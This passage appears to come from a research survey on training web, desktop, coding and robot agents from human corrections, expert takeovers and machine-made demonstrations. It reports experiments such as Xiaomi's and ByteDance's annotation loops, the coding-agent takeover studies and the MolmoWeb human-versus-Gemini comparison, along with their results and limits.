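Xiaomi's choice also makes practical sense because a user who asks a phone to book a train ticket won't wait for an annotator to approve each tap. A company that wants to learn from real use therefore has to work from finished attempts. ByteDance can pause at any time because it assigns tasks to annotators in an environment it controls. Developers of web agents could use both methods, correcting failures from real use afterwards and reserving live supervision for new sites or new kinds of task, where the agent still makes many mistakes.

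### Recording a whole task

A recorder has to pair every action with the screen on which the person acted, which is hard in a browser. In MolmoWeb's Chrome extension, recorded events and screenshots can get out of sync if someone clicks before the page has loaded. Gupta and colleagues therefore asked workers to wait for the extension to take a screenshot after each action, and to take one by hand if it didn't. The extension warned workers who went too fast. As a result, the recordings are cleaner and somewhat less natural than ordinary browsing.

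The workers followed a checklist for each task. For example, a worker might go to the Walgreens site, search for coffee, filter by brand and by availability for pickup, and open the most relevant product. Gupta and colleagues wrote some of these lists from templates and had language models generate others. They also produced less detailed versions of each instruction, down to "Find Lavazza coffee for pickup at walgreens". Training could pair the same recording with any of these versions, so the model was trained on the short requests people usually make as well as on step-by-step instructions.

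The checklist can also be used to split recordings into shorter demonstrations. Each ticked item marks the end of a segment, and the subtask becomes that segment's instruction. The team got about 116,000 segments from 36,000 recordings. A team that works from failures could record only the subtask its agent failed. If the agent can search but not filter, a person could demonstrate just the filtering, starting from the page where the agent got stuck. Reviewers could also use a checklist to see which part of a task the agent had failed.

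When an agent has failed a task, a worker's note that a subtask is impossible would often be more useful than the recording, because developers can learn from it that the agent may have had no way to succeed.

Wang and colleagues built a tool that records activity across the annotator's own computer. It runs in the background and saves screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. Annotators chose their own tasks from about 200 applications and websites, reviewed each recording, and submitted it with a description of the goal. The team rejected tasks of fewer than five steps and graded the rest on how clear, varied and complex they were. The 22,625 published recordings average 18.6 steps.

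Recording on people's own computers captures real files, settings and clutter, but also private information. Annotators signed a consent form, and their recordings stayed on their machines until they had reviewed and uploaded them. Team members and an AI model then checked each task, though the model sometimes wrongly flagged a password field that was visible but empty. The team rejected any recording that contained private information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for consent this openly excludes people who decline once they understand the risks. Companies that take failures from production logs reach a wider range of users, but those users did not set out to record anything and get no chance to review the data first.

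For *UI-Mate*, Tencent recorded people's real workflows because its automatically generated data favoured tasks that agents could already do. The team also breaks failed or stalled attempts into small subtasks and adds these to the list of tasks that agents attempt, so a failure can shape the training data without a person demonstrating the task.

Tencent checks its human recordings in two ways. A program looks for broken files and for actions whose details do not match their type, and an AI model judges whether the task was completed and whether each action fits the change on screen. The team replaces screenshots that give away the answer. It also replaces any taken before the page had finished loading with later frames, searching the original recording if necessary, and then checks the repaired step again. Human recordings are expensive, so repairing one is usually better than asking for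 another.

### Keeping people's mistakes

Earlier projects usually asked annotators for perfect demonstrations. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement, arguing that a model trained only on correct steps has little chance to learn how to detect and fix a wrong one.

The model that flags wrong or unnecessary steps compares the screenshots before and after each step and explains what went wrong. A second model then uses those explanations to write the reasoning for the following steps. That reasoning can therefore start by stating that the previous click opened the wrong menu, and the action that closes the menu remains a training target. Xiaomi handles its agent's mistakes in much the same way, keeping the mistake in the history and training the agent on the correction.

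However, people and agents make different mistakes. A person in an unfamiliar program may open several menus to find a setting. Gupta and colleagues report that MolmoWeb sometimes keeps clicking the same place or scrolling without recovering, which few people would do for long. Human mistakes can teach an agent the general habit of checking the result of its last action, but it needs examples from its own attempts to learn to handle its characteristic errors.

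The evidence for keeping mistakes in the recordings is indirect. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 recordings, once with shorter reasoning and once with reasoning that included reflection on errors. The first version succeeded on 11.5% of OSWorld tasks and the second on 15.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second was better at correcting itself. But its training reasoning also contained more planning and memory, and both versions learned from the same human recordings. A direct test would compare training on those recordings with training on copies that had the mistakes and their repairs removed.

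### Spoken reasoning and written reasoning

ByteDance tried to add reasoning to finished recordings, but this failed. It then installed a recording tool on annotators' own computers and asked them to talk while they worked. Speech recognition turned the audio into text, a language model rewrote the text into coherent reasoning, and the system matched each passage with the action on screen. Two annotators reviewed each recording.

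For its think-aloud data, ByteDance recruited experts to demonstrate complex tasks and novices to attempt unfamiliar ones by trial and error and by searching the web for help. The novices' recordings are closer to the situation of a failing agent because they include wrong turns and the reasoning used to recover from them. ByteDance used the think-aloud data for continual pre-training. It also collects live annotations for fine-tuning, where the reasoning comes from the agent's proposals and the annotators' replacements.

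For *UI-Mate*, Tencent used a teacher model to write the reasoning after the recording, one step at a time, from the same prompt and history that the agent would have when it acted. Automatic checks rejected a step's reasoning if it described an action other than the recorded one or used information the agent would not have at that moment.

Xiaomi also has a model write its agent's reasoning, and applies two tests to the result. The thought must describe exactly the recorded action, and that action must follow from the plan and what is on screen. The second test is meant to catch reasoning that only justifies an action the model was already given. Xiaomi's format has a separate field for reflection, which appears only when the screen contradicts the previous plan, so the agent has a fixed place to record that something has gone wrong.

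ByteDance describes its failed pilot in one sentence and gives no figures. None of these teams compared spoken and written reasoning on the same recordings. Gupta and colleagues also had thoughts added to their recordings afterwards, and they list the style and quality of those thoughts among several possible reasons why human recordings helped MolmoWeb less than expected.

Correcting failures allows a compromise that takes less work. Xiaomi's annotators write one short reason as they decide what the agent should have done. This records their actual reasoning at the most important step, and a model can expand it into whatever format the agent uses.

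### The missing experiment

Neither Xiaomi nor ByteDance reports an experiment that isolates the effect of its human corrections. Both have strong agents and believe the corrections helped, but each changed many things at once.

Xiaomi's agent completed 72.0% of the tasks in RealMobile and 78.9% in AndroidWorld, a public benchmark that runs on a simulated phone. The team fine-tuned the agent on data from four sources, one of which was corrected actions, and then trained it with two stages of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data totals about 1.2 million steps, but the team does not report how many are human corrections. The team did not train a version without the corrections, and it does not report results from before and after a round of the loop.

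The scores also don't show whether the corrections helped. UI-Venus-1.5, the strongest earlier system in Xiaomi's AndroidWorld comparison, scored 77.6% there, nearly the same as Xiaomi's agent, but only 21.0% on RealMobile. Xiaomi concludes that training on real devices matters. That may well be true, but its agent's training data also covered many of the apps in RealMobile, including Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and Weibo. Familiarity with those apps could produce a large gap even if the corrections contributed nothing.

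ByteDance's agent scored 88.2% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, compared with 75.8% for its predecessor, UI-TARS-1.5. In the last round of training, the model scored 83.7% after fine-tuning, and the final reinforcement learning added 4.5 points. The other 7.9 points reflect everything else that changed between the two versions, including the live annotation, the think-aloud recordings and the earlier rounds of reinforcement learning. The team analyzed only the reinforcement learning in detail.

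The other teams did not set out to measure the effect of corrections. Wang and colleagues found that adding human recordings improved performance. For instance, increasing the Ubuntu recordings from 3,000 to 10,000 raised average performance across three benchmarks by a relative 72%. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from complete demonstrations, but the tasks were not ones it had failed. Gupta and colleagues compared human recordings with machine-made ones. Tencent's human recordings are also complete workflows, so even a test that removed them would not measure the value of correcting failures.

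Reports like these are still good evidence of what is practical. They show that annotators can find first errors in real logs, that a system can pause an agent at every step for approval, and that teams can repair many flawed recordings. ByteDance's account of its failed pilot is also informative, since companies have little reason to publish what did not work. When competing teams make the same choice, such as keeping a mistake in the history but excluding it from the targets, that is a modest reason to copy it, but it does not show how much the choice contributes. A company that tried corrections and gave them up probably wouldn't have reported it.

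Xiaomi could run the missing experiment by fine-tuning once more on the same data without the human corrections, then applying the same reinforcement learning. It would need a larger test than RealMobile, however. With 100 tasks and four runs of each agent, chance variation between runs alone could give the difference between two agents' scores a standard error of up to about 3 points. An improvement of 2 or 3 points might be well worth the cost of the corrections, but it could easily go undetected on RealMobile.

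## Experiments on corrections and complete demonstrations

The ideal comparison would split the web tasks an agent failed between two groups of people, each working the same number of hours. One group would demonstrate each task from the start, and the other would take over partway or correct a step. The developers would then retrain one copy of the agent on each group's recordings. The experiments below come close to this, but with other agents: coding agents helped by a stronger AI model, a small model that clicks through annotation software, and robots operated by people.

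### Taking over from a coding agent

Lauffer and colleagues trained agents to fix software bugs. An agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, sometimes for 80 turns, then submits a patch, and the project's tests show whether the patch works. The agent being trained is called the student. The expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a student with 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and another model with 32 billion parameters for a student with 7 billion.

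They produced the training data as follows:

1. The student starts work on a bug.
2. At a random turn, from 0 to 30, the expert takes over. A program rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, and nothing tells the expert that another model did the earlier work.
3. The expert continues until it submits a patch or runs out of turns.
4. The researchers discard the run if the tests fail, or if the student submitted a patch before the expert could take over.
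5. They also discard runs with obvious loops, meaning the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.
6. During training, they mask the student's turns. These stay in the history, but only the expert's turns are targets.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the faulty code. Claude then found it, wrote a patch and tested it.

The larger student originally fixed 31.2% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. Training on 3,000 complete demonstrations by Claude raised this to 36.0%, but training on a mixture of 961 takeovers and 961 complete demonstrations raised it to 39.0%. The student trained on the mixture fixed 23 more bugs than it did when trained on 2,000 complete demonstrations. If the two results came from separate samples of bugs, this gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, so this comparison alone is not conclusive.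 The smaller student also did better with takeovers, by a relative 14%.

The best result, 40.0%, came from 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete demonstrations. In early experiments, a mixture had also worked better than either kind of data alone. This fits Li and Zhang's cliff-edge example, in which the learner needs demonstrations to cover the usual route and a few corrections for the places where it strays.

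Masking made a large difference for the larger student. When Lauffer and colleagues trained it on its own turns as well as Claude's, it fixed only 31.8% of the bugs, and the benefit of the takeovers almost vanished. Masking made no difference to the smaller student, but the loop filter did. Without the filter, its score on a different set of bugs fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before training. Only about 8% of its runs contained loops, and all of those runs had passed the tests. The smaller student's expert was also prone to loops, so the targets probably included some of them. A person is unlikely to reread the same file 20 times, but the result still shows that checking only the final outcome with a program can let very poor demonstrations through.

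The best time for the expert to take over is less clear. Lauffer and colleagues trained the student separately on three sets of equal size, with takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, and it fixed 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the bugs, respectively. They conclude that later takeovers help more, but the first and last sets differ by only 8 bugs out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also differs from asking for help after a failure, because the expert took over at a random moment, when some students were presumably doing well. Random takeovers sample the student's situations more broadly than takeovers after failures, but they would waste a person's time whenever the agent needed no help.

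It is also not obvious that the takeovers taught the student to recover when a run went wrong. An AI judge sorted the failed runs by cause. Among those that ended without a patch, the student got stuck in a loop in 51.9% after training on the even mixture and in 50.0% after training on 3,000 complete demonstrations. If takeovers mainly taught recovery, one would expect fewer loops after the even mixture.

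One reason may be that the tests remove every failure that the expert, Claude, could not repair, so the training data contain few of the mistakes it could not fix. In the main collection, 62.3% of the runs passed, but only 12% did on a second, harder set of bugs. Demonstrations by people who take over from a web agent would have the same gap if the developers kept only the tasks those people finished.

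### Asking the expert at every turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to DAgger. As in the original algorithm, a weighted random draw at each turn determines whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher supplies the training target either way. The teacher acts less often in later rounds.

They compared this with takeovers, in which the teacher also labels the student's turns before the switch. This part grows longer in later rounds.

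The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. All trained on real bugs from a collection of 2,338. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified bugs that each student then fixed. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
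| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Complete demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Takeovers, with every turn labelled | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Mixed turns, with every turn labelled | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Both students improved most with mixed turns, which beat complete demonstrations by 4.4 and 6.4 points but beat takeovers by only 2.8 and 2.5 points, or about a dozen bugs. The results therefore support asking the expert about situations the student reached more strongly than they support any particular way of sharing control.

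Adding more complete demonstrations eventually stopped helping. On a subset of 100 bugs, the smaller student's score peaked at 20% and slipped to 19% with the most data, while with mixed turns it reached 26%. Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's probabilities differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached alone. With complete demonstrations, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With either kind of shared control, it stayed near 0.10. This is fairly direct evidence of covariate shift, because the student diverged from its teacher in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

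The results also help settle how to use the agent's own turns in training. Theory suggests that a training set should include situations in which the agent was already right. In the experiment by Lauffer and colleagues, using the student's actions as targets in those situations did harm or had no effect, but Li and colleagues got good results when the teacher provided the targets. An agent's unreviewed steps before a takeover therefore probably belong only in the history. This conclusion doesn't extend to steps that a person has approved one by one, as ByteDance's annotators do, because neither experiment tested them.

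### When corrections change nothing

In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, Chandok and Park (2026) report a failure of DAgger on tasks that look more like web browsing. Their model sees screenshots and chooses where to click in software for labelling scientific images. The original demonstrations for nine tasks came from programs that imitate human annotators, including their mistakes and corrections.

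The model never completed two of the tasks. In one, it has to mark the head and tail of four to eight animals in each of ten video frames. In the other, it has to mark body parts on animals whose limbs move between frames. A typical attempt at either takes hundreds of clicks.

For each task, Chandok and Park collected 50 attempts in which the model chose 90% of the actions and a scripted expert chose 10%. They added these attempts to the original demonstrations, so that about a quarter of the data was new, and trained the model further. In 30 test runs per task, its success rate stayed at 0%, and it ran out of steps in all 60 runs without placing a marker. They conclude that the tasks are fundamentally difficult for the model and that drift away from the demonstrations does not explain its failures.

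A separate test partly supports this. Chandok and Park gave the model a correct history and asked only for the next click, and it placed body-part markers within five pixels of the target 37.1% of the time. Because the model often missed even when all the earlier steps were correct, keeping it on the expert's path would not fix all of its errors.

The experiment is still a weak test of DAgger, partly because it had only one round of data collection. A model that cannot place its first marker will spend most of its attempts near the start of the task, so the new data may contain little about the later steps. The task's difficulty also depends on the model. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash, which received a written description of the task and its current state, completed 53.1% of its attempts at the head-and-tail task.

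Developers of web agents can run the same check before paying for corrections, by showing the agent the screens and histories from successful demonstrations and measuring how often it picks the right next action. If it does badly there too, correcting its later mistakes is unlikely to help much, and it probably needs a stronger model or demonstrations of the basic skill.

Complete demonstrations can teach a model to recover from mistakes, at least from the kinds they contain. Chandok and Park also tested an easier task, in which the model had to click coloured dots in order. In the demonstrations, 9.2% of the placements were mistakes that the simulated annotator then undid. The trained model made mistakes in only 1.0% of its placements, but when the researchers put it in a state just after a mistake, it chose "undo" almost every time.

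### People correcting robots

Stronger models can take over work on a bug at any hour and at any turn. The robot experiments use human experts, so they are closer to the practice of asking a person for a demonstration after a failure.

In *RoboFailAtlas*, a robot first learned from ordinary demonstrations to stack two blocks and to put a block in a basket. Operators then recorded additional data to train two further policies. For one, they demonstrated the tasks from normal starting positions. For the other, they finished the task from states in which the robot's initial policy had missed a grasp, dropped the block or placed it badly. The two policies received matched amounts of human action data and training.

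The policy trained on corrections did better on both tasks, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The reported relative gain of 8.9% implies success rates of about 86% and 79%. Each policy had 50 trials per task, so the difference is seven successes in 100 trials, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The result is in the expected direction, but a repeat of the experiment could plausibly find no difference.

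Comparing methods on equal amounts of human action data also leaves out some of the time that corrections take, because the robot has to fail before an operator can correct it. Failures that arise during normal use take no extra time, but an operator who has to watch until one occurs may spend more time waiting than demonstrating.

It is also unclear what the corrections added, because they differed from the ordinary demonstrations both in starting from failure states and in concentrating on what the robot did badly. A second experiment in *RoboFailAtlas* suggests that concentrating on weaknesses can help even without corrections. The researchers took a fixed pool of successful demonstrations in simulation and trained more on the segments that showed actions at which the robot was weak. Average success was 46.2%, against 39.6% with the same amount of randomly chosen data. The gain was uneven,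 and on one of the five tasks the targeted choice was 7 points worse.

An older method, *AdaDemo*, also targets failures without starting from them. It adds a full demonstration for every failed attempt and keeps testing until the policy reaches a set number of successes $E$, so a task with success rate $p$ gets about

$$\frac{E}{p} - E$$

new demonstrations. With $E = 10$, a task that succeeds 20% of the time gets about 40, and one that succeeds 80% of the time gets two or three. On two sets of simulated robot tasks, this outperformed spreading new demonstrations evenly, with a half and a third as much data.

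*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. An operator places the objects, watches a robot arm and takes over when it goes wrong. Some attempts repeat the exact starting positions from which the robot failed in its last test, and the rest use the positions it has tried least. The method relies on failures being clustered around certain starting positions. In one example, a policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions.

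After a serious mistake, the operator first completes the task from where the robot went wrong, then puts the objects back where they started and demonstrates the whole task. Ankile and colleagues call this second recording a counterfactual demonstration. If the robot dropped a pen, the correction shows how to pick it up again, and the full demonstration shows how to carry it without dropping it. When the robot needs only a small nudge, the operator skips the second recording because the correction already shows the intended behaviour.

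For two of the tasks, Ankile and colleagues also collected data without these extra demonstrations. The table gives success rates on starting positions that neither policy was trained on.

| Task and round | Corrections only | Corrections and full demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a holder, round 1 | 14% | 38% |
| Put a pen in a holder, round 2 | 48% | 47% |
| Put a nut on a peg, round 1 | 28% | 34% |
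| Put a nut on a peg, round 2 | 40% | 54% |

The two versions also performed similarly on the nut task by the third and fourth rounds. Full demonstrations seem to help most while the robot is weak, when a correction may show it how to recover from a mistake without showing it how to do the task. The first gap on the pen task is large for tests of about 50 attempts. But each version had only one sequence of data collection, so some of the difference could come from the particular mistakes that occurred during it.

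The budget also favours the full demonstrations somewhat. Each one replaced another attempt, so both versions had the same number of attempts per round. But a person controls the robot throughout a full demonstration and often for only a small part of a corrected attempt. Ankile and colleagues exclude the full demonstrations when they report how much of the time people were in control. A comparison based on minutes of human work might show a smaller early advantage.

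The complete method beat HG-DAgger with evenly spread starting positions by 34, 10 and 16 points on the three real tasks. This comparison cannot show how much the demonstrations helped, because the method also used a second model, trained on both failures and successes, to choose among the robot's possible actions.

A result from Ankile and colleagues also agrees with the masking experiment on coding agents. In simulation, adding successful stretches of the robot's own behaviour to the human data lowered the success rate by 3.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.5), so even robot actions that led to success were poorer training targets than human ones.

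With a web agent, a person can give a version of the counterfactual demonstration that takes less work. In the flight search, a person who takes over after step 4 can also correct that step on the recording, instead of searching for the flight again from the beginning. A full repeat is more useful when the agent's whole approach was wrong, for example when it tried to find a refund form through a shop's product search.

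### Calling the operator after a failed preview

In the robot experiments so far, a person is present from the start. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, call one in only when needed. Cameras keep a simulated copy of the workspace up to date, and a virtual robot first tries each task there, which takes one or two seconds. If it succeeds, the real robot repeats its movements. If it hits an obstacle or misses its target, an operator demonstrates the task in virtual reality, and the policy trains in the simulation until it succeeds.

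The demonstrations were hard to record. The operator had five seconds to guide the arm around an obstacle to the target without touching anything. Recording 10 demonstrations that met this standard took 230 attempts and 35 minutes. When the operator could stop just short of the target, it took 77 attempts and 10 minutes.

The robot probably did not need the ten complete demonstrations. Policies that practised with them succeeded in 100% of test attempts, but so did policies that practised for just as long without any. The demonstrations did reduce contact with obstacles and walls during practice, from an average of 422 attempts to between 124 and 134, out of about 3,000. Two other methods, which pushed the policy to copy the human movements directly, succeeded in only 33% and 50% of test attempts.

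Sun and colleagues then changed the scene in three ways, using scripted demonstrations instead of human ones. With an extra pillar in the robot's path, their method reached 83%, compared with 0% for practice alone. When they moved the target, both reached 67%. With a tall box in the way, both reached only 17%, while direct imitation reached 100%. Whether a demonstration was needed, and how best to use it, therefore depended on how the scene had changed.

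This is a reason for experiments on web agents to include a control in which the agent practises without human help. If the agent can retry a failed task in a safe copy of the site, and a program can recognise success, retrying may solve the problem before anyone records a demonstration. The case for involving a person is much stronger when every retry fails.

### From model experts to people

The coding experiments have larger samples, but their experts differ from human demonstrators in several ways. Li and colleagues ask the teacher for an action at every turn of every run, which a person could provide only by supervising the whole attempt. Tossing a coin to decide who acts at each step would be even more awkward, since a person might have to act at one step, watch the agent for the next two, and then act again. Takeovers suit people better, although they scored slightly lower.

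A model expert also gets exactly the same input as the student and outputs its reasoning in the same form. A person may act on knowledge that isn't on the page, and a recording of their actions contains no reasoning. But a person may be able to finish tasks that even the best available model fails, which is where human help is most valuable. Lauffer and colleagues suggest human experts as an extension of their method but did not test them.

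People also need time to understand what the agent has done. Claude can process 29 turns of someone else's work before its first action, but a person who takes over a browser must work out which filters the agent has set, which tabs matter and what it has already typed. They may prefer to start again, which would produce a full demonstration with an odd beginning. Whether takeovers remain better value than full demonstrations depends heavily on how long this takes, which none of these experiments measured on the web.

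### Can a failed state be restored?

A step correction needs only the recording of the failed attempt. A full demonstration needs the task's starting state, and a takeover needs the state in which the agent failed. Researchers could provide all three in the coding and robot experiments. A coding agent works in its own copy of the software, which researchers can reset repeatedly. The expert took over while that copy was still running. Ankile and colleagues gave the operator a diagram that showed where to put each object.

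Even with robots, people cannalways undo a failure. *AdaDemo* collects demonstrations only from starting states, partly because a cup that has fallen off the table may be impossible to recover. In the experiments by Ankile and colleagues, people and robots together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts during data collection, but an object knocked off the table ended the attempt.

If someone is available when the agent fails on a live website, the easiest solution is for them to take over in the open browser session, so that it doesn't have to be restored. A reviewer who reads the logs the next day can't do this, because the login may have expired and the site may have emptied the basket.

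Developers can sometimes recreate the state by replaying the agent's clicks. In the flight search, four actions bring back the results page with "1 stop" ticked, and these actions change nothing on the airline's side. Prices may have changed since the original run, so $184 might no longer be the right answer, but that does not affect the correction of the filter. Before the person starts, the developers should compare the recreated page with the recording, because a new layout or a cookie notice can make a replayed click land in the wrong place.

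Replaying a click is dangerous when it has lasting effects. For example, repeating "Place order" buys a second item. The replay would have to stop before that click, which is often also the most useful place for the demonstration to begin.

Some failures cannot be undone. If the agent has emailed a contract to the wrong person, a human who takes over can only show how to limit the damage, perhaps by telling that person and then sending the contract to the right one. A full demonstration may also be impossible, for example if the task was to cancel one subscription and the agent has already cancelled all of them. The agent needs an example of the right action before the irreversible step, which a human can provide by correcting the recording or by demonstrating the task in a test account.

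This also skews the data, because purchases, messages and deletions are much harder to recreate than searches and half-filled forms. A team that collects takeovers wherever it can will get many examples of changing a filter and few of noticing the wrong recipient, although a wrong recipient does users far more harm than a wrong filter.

Copies of websites would solve much of the problem. Developers can save a copy's state before every action and let a person start from any saved state, as with software. But a copy may lack the real site's expired logins, changing stock and security checks, and it needs maintenance as the original changes. Sun and colleagues could keep their simulation accurate by pointing a camera at a table, but a developer outside an airline has no comparable view of its booking system. A copy is therefore better suited to practising recovery than to learning how the airline's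 site behaves today.

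## Experiments comparing human and machine-made demonstrations

When a web agent fails a task, its developers can ask a person to demonstrate it or ask a stronger AI model to try. Gupta and colleagues compared these two sources while developing MolmoWeb. People and a model worked from the same instructions on real websites, and the model's trajectories were much better training data. But these were not tasks that an agent had failed, and many failed tasks have no machine-made demonstration.

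### The same tasks, recorded by people and by a model

The machine demonstrations came from an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It read each page's accessibility tree and picked elements by number. The team saved a screenshot at every step and converted each pick into a click at screen coordinates, so that MolmoWeb could learn from these trajectories as it did from human recordings.

Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 human trajectories and 2,700 machine-made ones on the same tasks, then trained one model on each set, mixed with other data. In a separate experiment, they used much larger sets whose tasks were not matched. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed. DeepShop is a benchmark of shopping tasks.

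| Trajectories used in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 human | 35.4% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| 2,700 machine-made, same tasks | 53.0% | 16.8% | 24.4% |
| 28,000 human | 27.8% | 13.2% | not reported |
| 106,000 machine-made | 67.8% | 22.0% | not reported |
| All 134,000 | 68.5% | 21.4% | not reported |

On the matched tasks, the success rate with machine-made data was about one and a half times the rate with human data on WebVoyager and nearly twice the rate on Online-Mind2Web. Matching the number of trajectories probably favoured the human data. In MolmoWeb's final collection, human recordings average 20.8 steps and those from this kind of agent average 11.4. The tasks in that collection differ, but if the matched sets had similar average lengths, the human set contained more training examples.

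The matched sets also contain other data, so they are hard to compare with the larger sets. That data is presumably why training with 2,700 human trajectories gave better results on WebVoyager than training with 28,000.

Adding 28,000 human trajectories to the machine-made ones changed little, which looks like strong evidence against human data. But more machine-made data might have added just as little. When Gupta and colleagues trained on only a tenth of their whole mixture, the model still scored 63.2% on WebVoyager, so the other nine tenths added just 5.3 points. If every tenfold increase adds about that much, going from 106,000 to 134,000 trajectories should add

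$$5.3 \times \log_{10}\frac{134}{106} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

The actual gain was 0.7 points. On Online-Mind2Web, the same calculation predicts a gain of 0.2 points, but the score fell by 0.6. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the matched comparison is much better evidence about the quality of human data.

### Why did the human recordings teach less?

Gupta and colleagues suggested several reasons but did not test them separately. One is that people explore, especially on unfamiliar sites, and the model learns their detours. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) tested this on robots by training four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. The hand's path was on average 33% longer in the demonstrations with pauses and detours. The trained robots smoothed out some of the jerky movements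 but kept most of the extra distance.

A web agent that copies detours also risks running out of steps. The models trained on the larger sets had 30 steps per task, whereas MolmoWeb's main results allow 100. If the matched models were also limited to 30, some of the gap may come from tasks that the human-trained model would have finished with more steps. Repeating the test with 100 steps would show how many tasks this affects.

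The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of who acted from the effect of who wrote the reasoning. Gemini generated its thoughts as it acted, while thoughts were added to the human recordings afterwards. This difference could matter, because Wang and colleagues found that richer reasoning improved an agent trained on the same human actions. To separate the two effects, one model could write new thoughts for both sets of trajectories.

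The machine always scrolled by one full screen, while people scrolled by varying amounts. Nothing on a page shows whether a person is about to scroll 400 pixels or 550, so the model cannot learn to predict the exact distance, and training it to do so is wasted effort. Developers can fix this by rounding the distances before training.

Rare actions are harder to fix. Only the human recordings included dragging and scrolling within one element, such as a list with its own scroll bar. A model trained on human data alone learned to scroll within elements, but with machine-made data added, it almost always tried to scroll the whole page, because the much larger machine-made set outweighed the human examples. An agent may fail a task precisely because it cannot scroll a list of departure times. Giving the human examples of scrolling within elements more weight in training might help.

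Gupta and colleagues also think that the accessibility tree helped Gemini take more direct routes. MolmoWeb sees only screenshots, but the tree mostly describes things that are also on the screen. For example, the tree might identify an icon as "Filters", and a model can learn to associate that icon with filtering. The theoretical warning about experts who know things the agent cannot see applies more to facts that a screenshot doesn't show, such as that a user has moved house.

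The machine-made data may also have suited the WebVoyager test. Gupta and colleagues used the WebVoyager judge both to select the machine-made trajectories for their main collection and to score the agent on WebVoyager. If the matched trajectories went through the same filter, the model may have learned to end tasks in ways that this judge accepts. That cannot explain the whole result, because machine-made data also gave better results on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge.

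Human data did even worse on desktop tasks. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's UI-TARS on the 22,500 human recordings from *OPENCUA*. Its success rate on OSWorld fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Training on 93,000 machine-made trajectories raised it to 45.0%, but these trajectories were also longer and covered applications closer to those in the test. Training on a sample of machine-made trajectories, for about as long as on the human data, gave 27.3%, so quantity does not explain the whole difference.

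The human recordings still had some value for training. *OPENCUA*'s own 7-billion-parameter agent, trained on a larger version of the same collection, scored 25.0% on OSWorld, according to Jung and colleagues. UI-TARS's score may have dropped partly because it was already specialised and was retrained on data in a different style. Even with the machine-made data, it scored only 11.7% early in training.

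Human demonstrations can also be far better than machine-made ones. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), robots trained on human demonstrations succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for robots trained on successful synthetic demonstrations. The two sets had the same number of demonstrations and the same source of starting states, and the policies and training budgets matched. The better source therefore seems to depend on the machine demonstrator and on how developers process the human recordings.

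### Tasks that machines cannot do

Developers usually keep a machine-made trajectory only if a judge decides that it succeeded. This removes bad examples, but also the tasks that the machine cannot do. On Online-Mind2Web, the Gemini agent completed 44.8% of tasks even with 100 steps, so one attempt per task would leave developers without a demonstration for more than half of the tasks.

Gupta and colleagues do not say whether they filtered the 2,700 matched trajectories in this way. If they did, the machine had succeeded at every matched task, and the result provides no direct evidence about tasks the machine fails. If they did not, the machine-made data produced better results even though some of the trajectories were probably failures. That would be more impressive, but the average scores still would not show which source helped more with the tasks the machine had failed.

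In *Towards Internet Scale Training for Agents*, filtering left 7,463 demonstrations, about 5% of the agent's attempts at tasks on 150,000 websites. The judge was fully confident of success in 16.7% of attempts. The researchers then discarded very short attempts, those in which the agent met a CAPTCHA, a block or a server error, and those that the judge was less sure were on the right track.

Machine-made demonstrations helped most where human data were scarce. Added to 32 human actions from Mind2Web, they raised the share of correct steps by a relative 89.5%, compared with 12.1% when added to 256. When added to all the available human data, they made little difference on the original test. They did raise accuracy by 156.3% on a broader range of sites, but the same machine pipeline produced that test's correct answers, so an agent could score well by reproducing the pipeline's patterns.

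Jung and colleagues have the same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, invent each task and carry it out, so that it does not propose tasks beyond its own ability. This is a sensible way to avoid wasted attempts, but it steers data collection away from tasks that agents cannot do.

A task that one agent fails may be easy for another system. MolmoWeb's teacher completed 55.3% of DeepShop tasks, compared with 42.3% for MolmoWeb itself, so it could probably demonstrate some of the tasks that MolmoWeb fails. *OS-Wizard* (2026) reports that machine-made trajectories raised an open model's success rate from 5.9% to 64.1% on ScienceBoard, a test of tasks in scientific software. People completed 59.8% of the ScienceBoard tasks, so asking a person does not guarantee a successful demonstration.

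Human demonstrations are therefore most valuable for tasks that people can do but every available model fails. A matched experiment on those tasks is impossible because no successful machine-made trajectories exist to compare. Developers could instead compare human demonstrations of the failed tasks with machine successes on similar but easier ones, but none of these studies did so.

### Human routes with model-written alternatives

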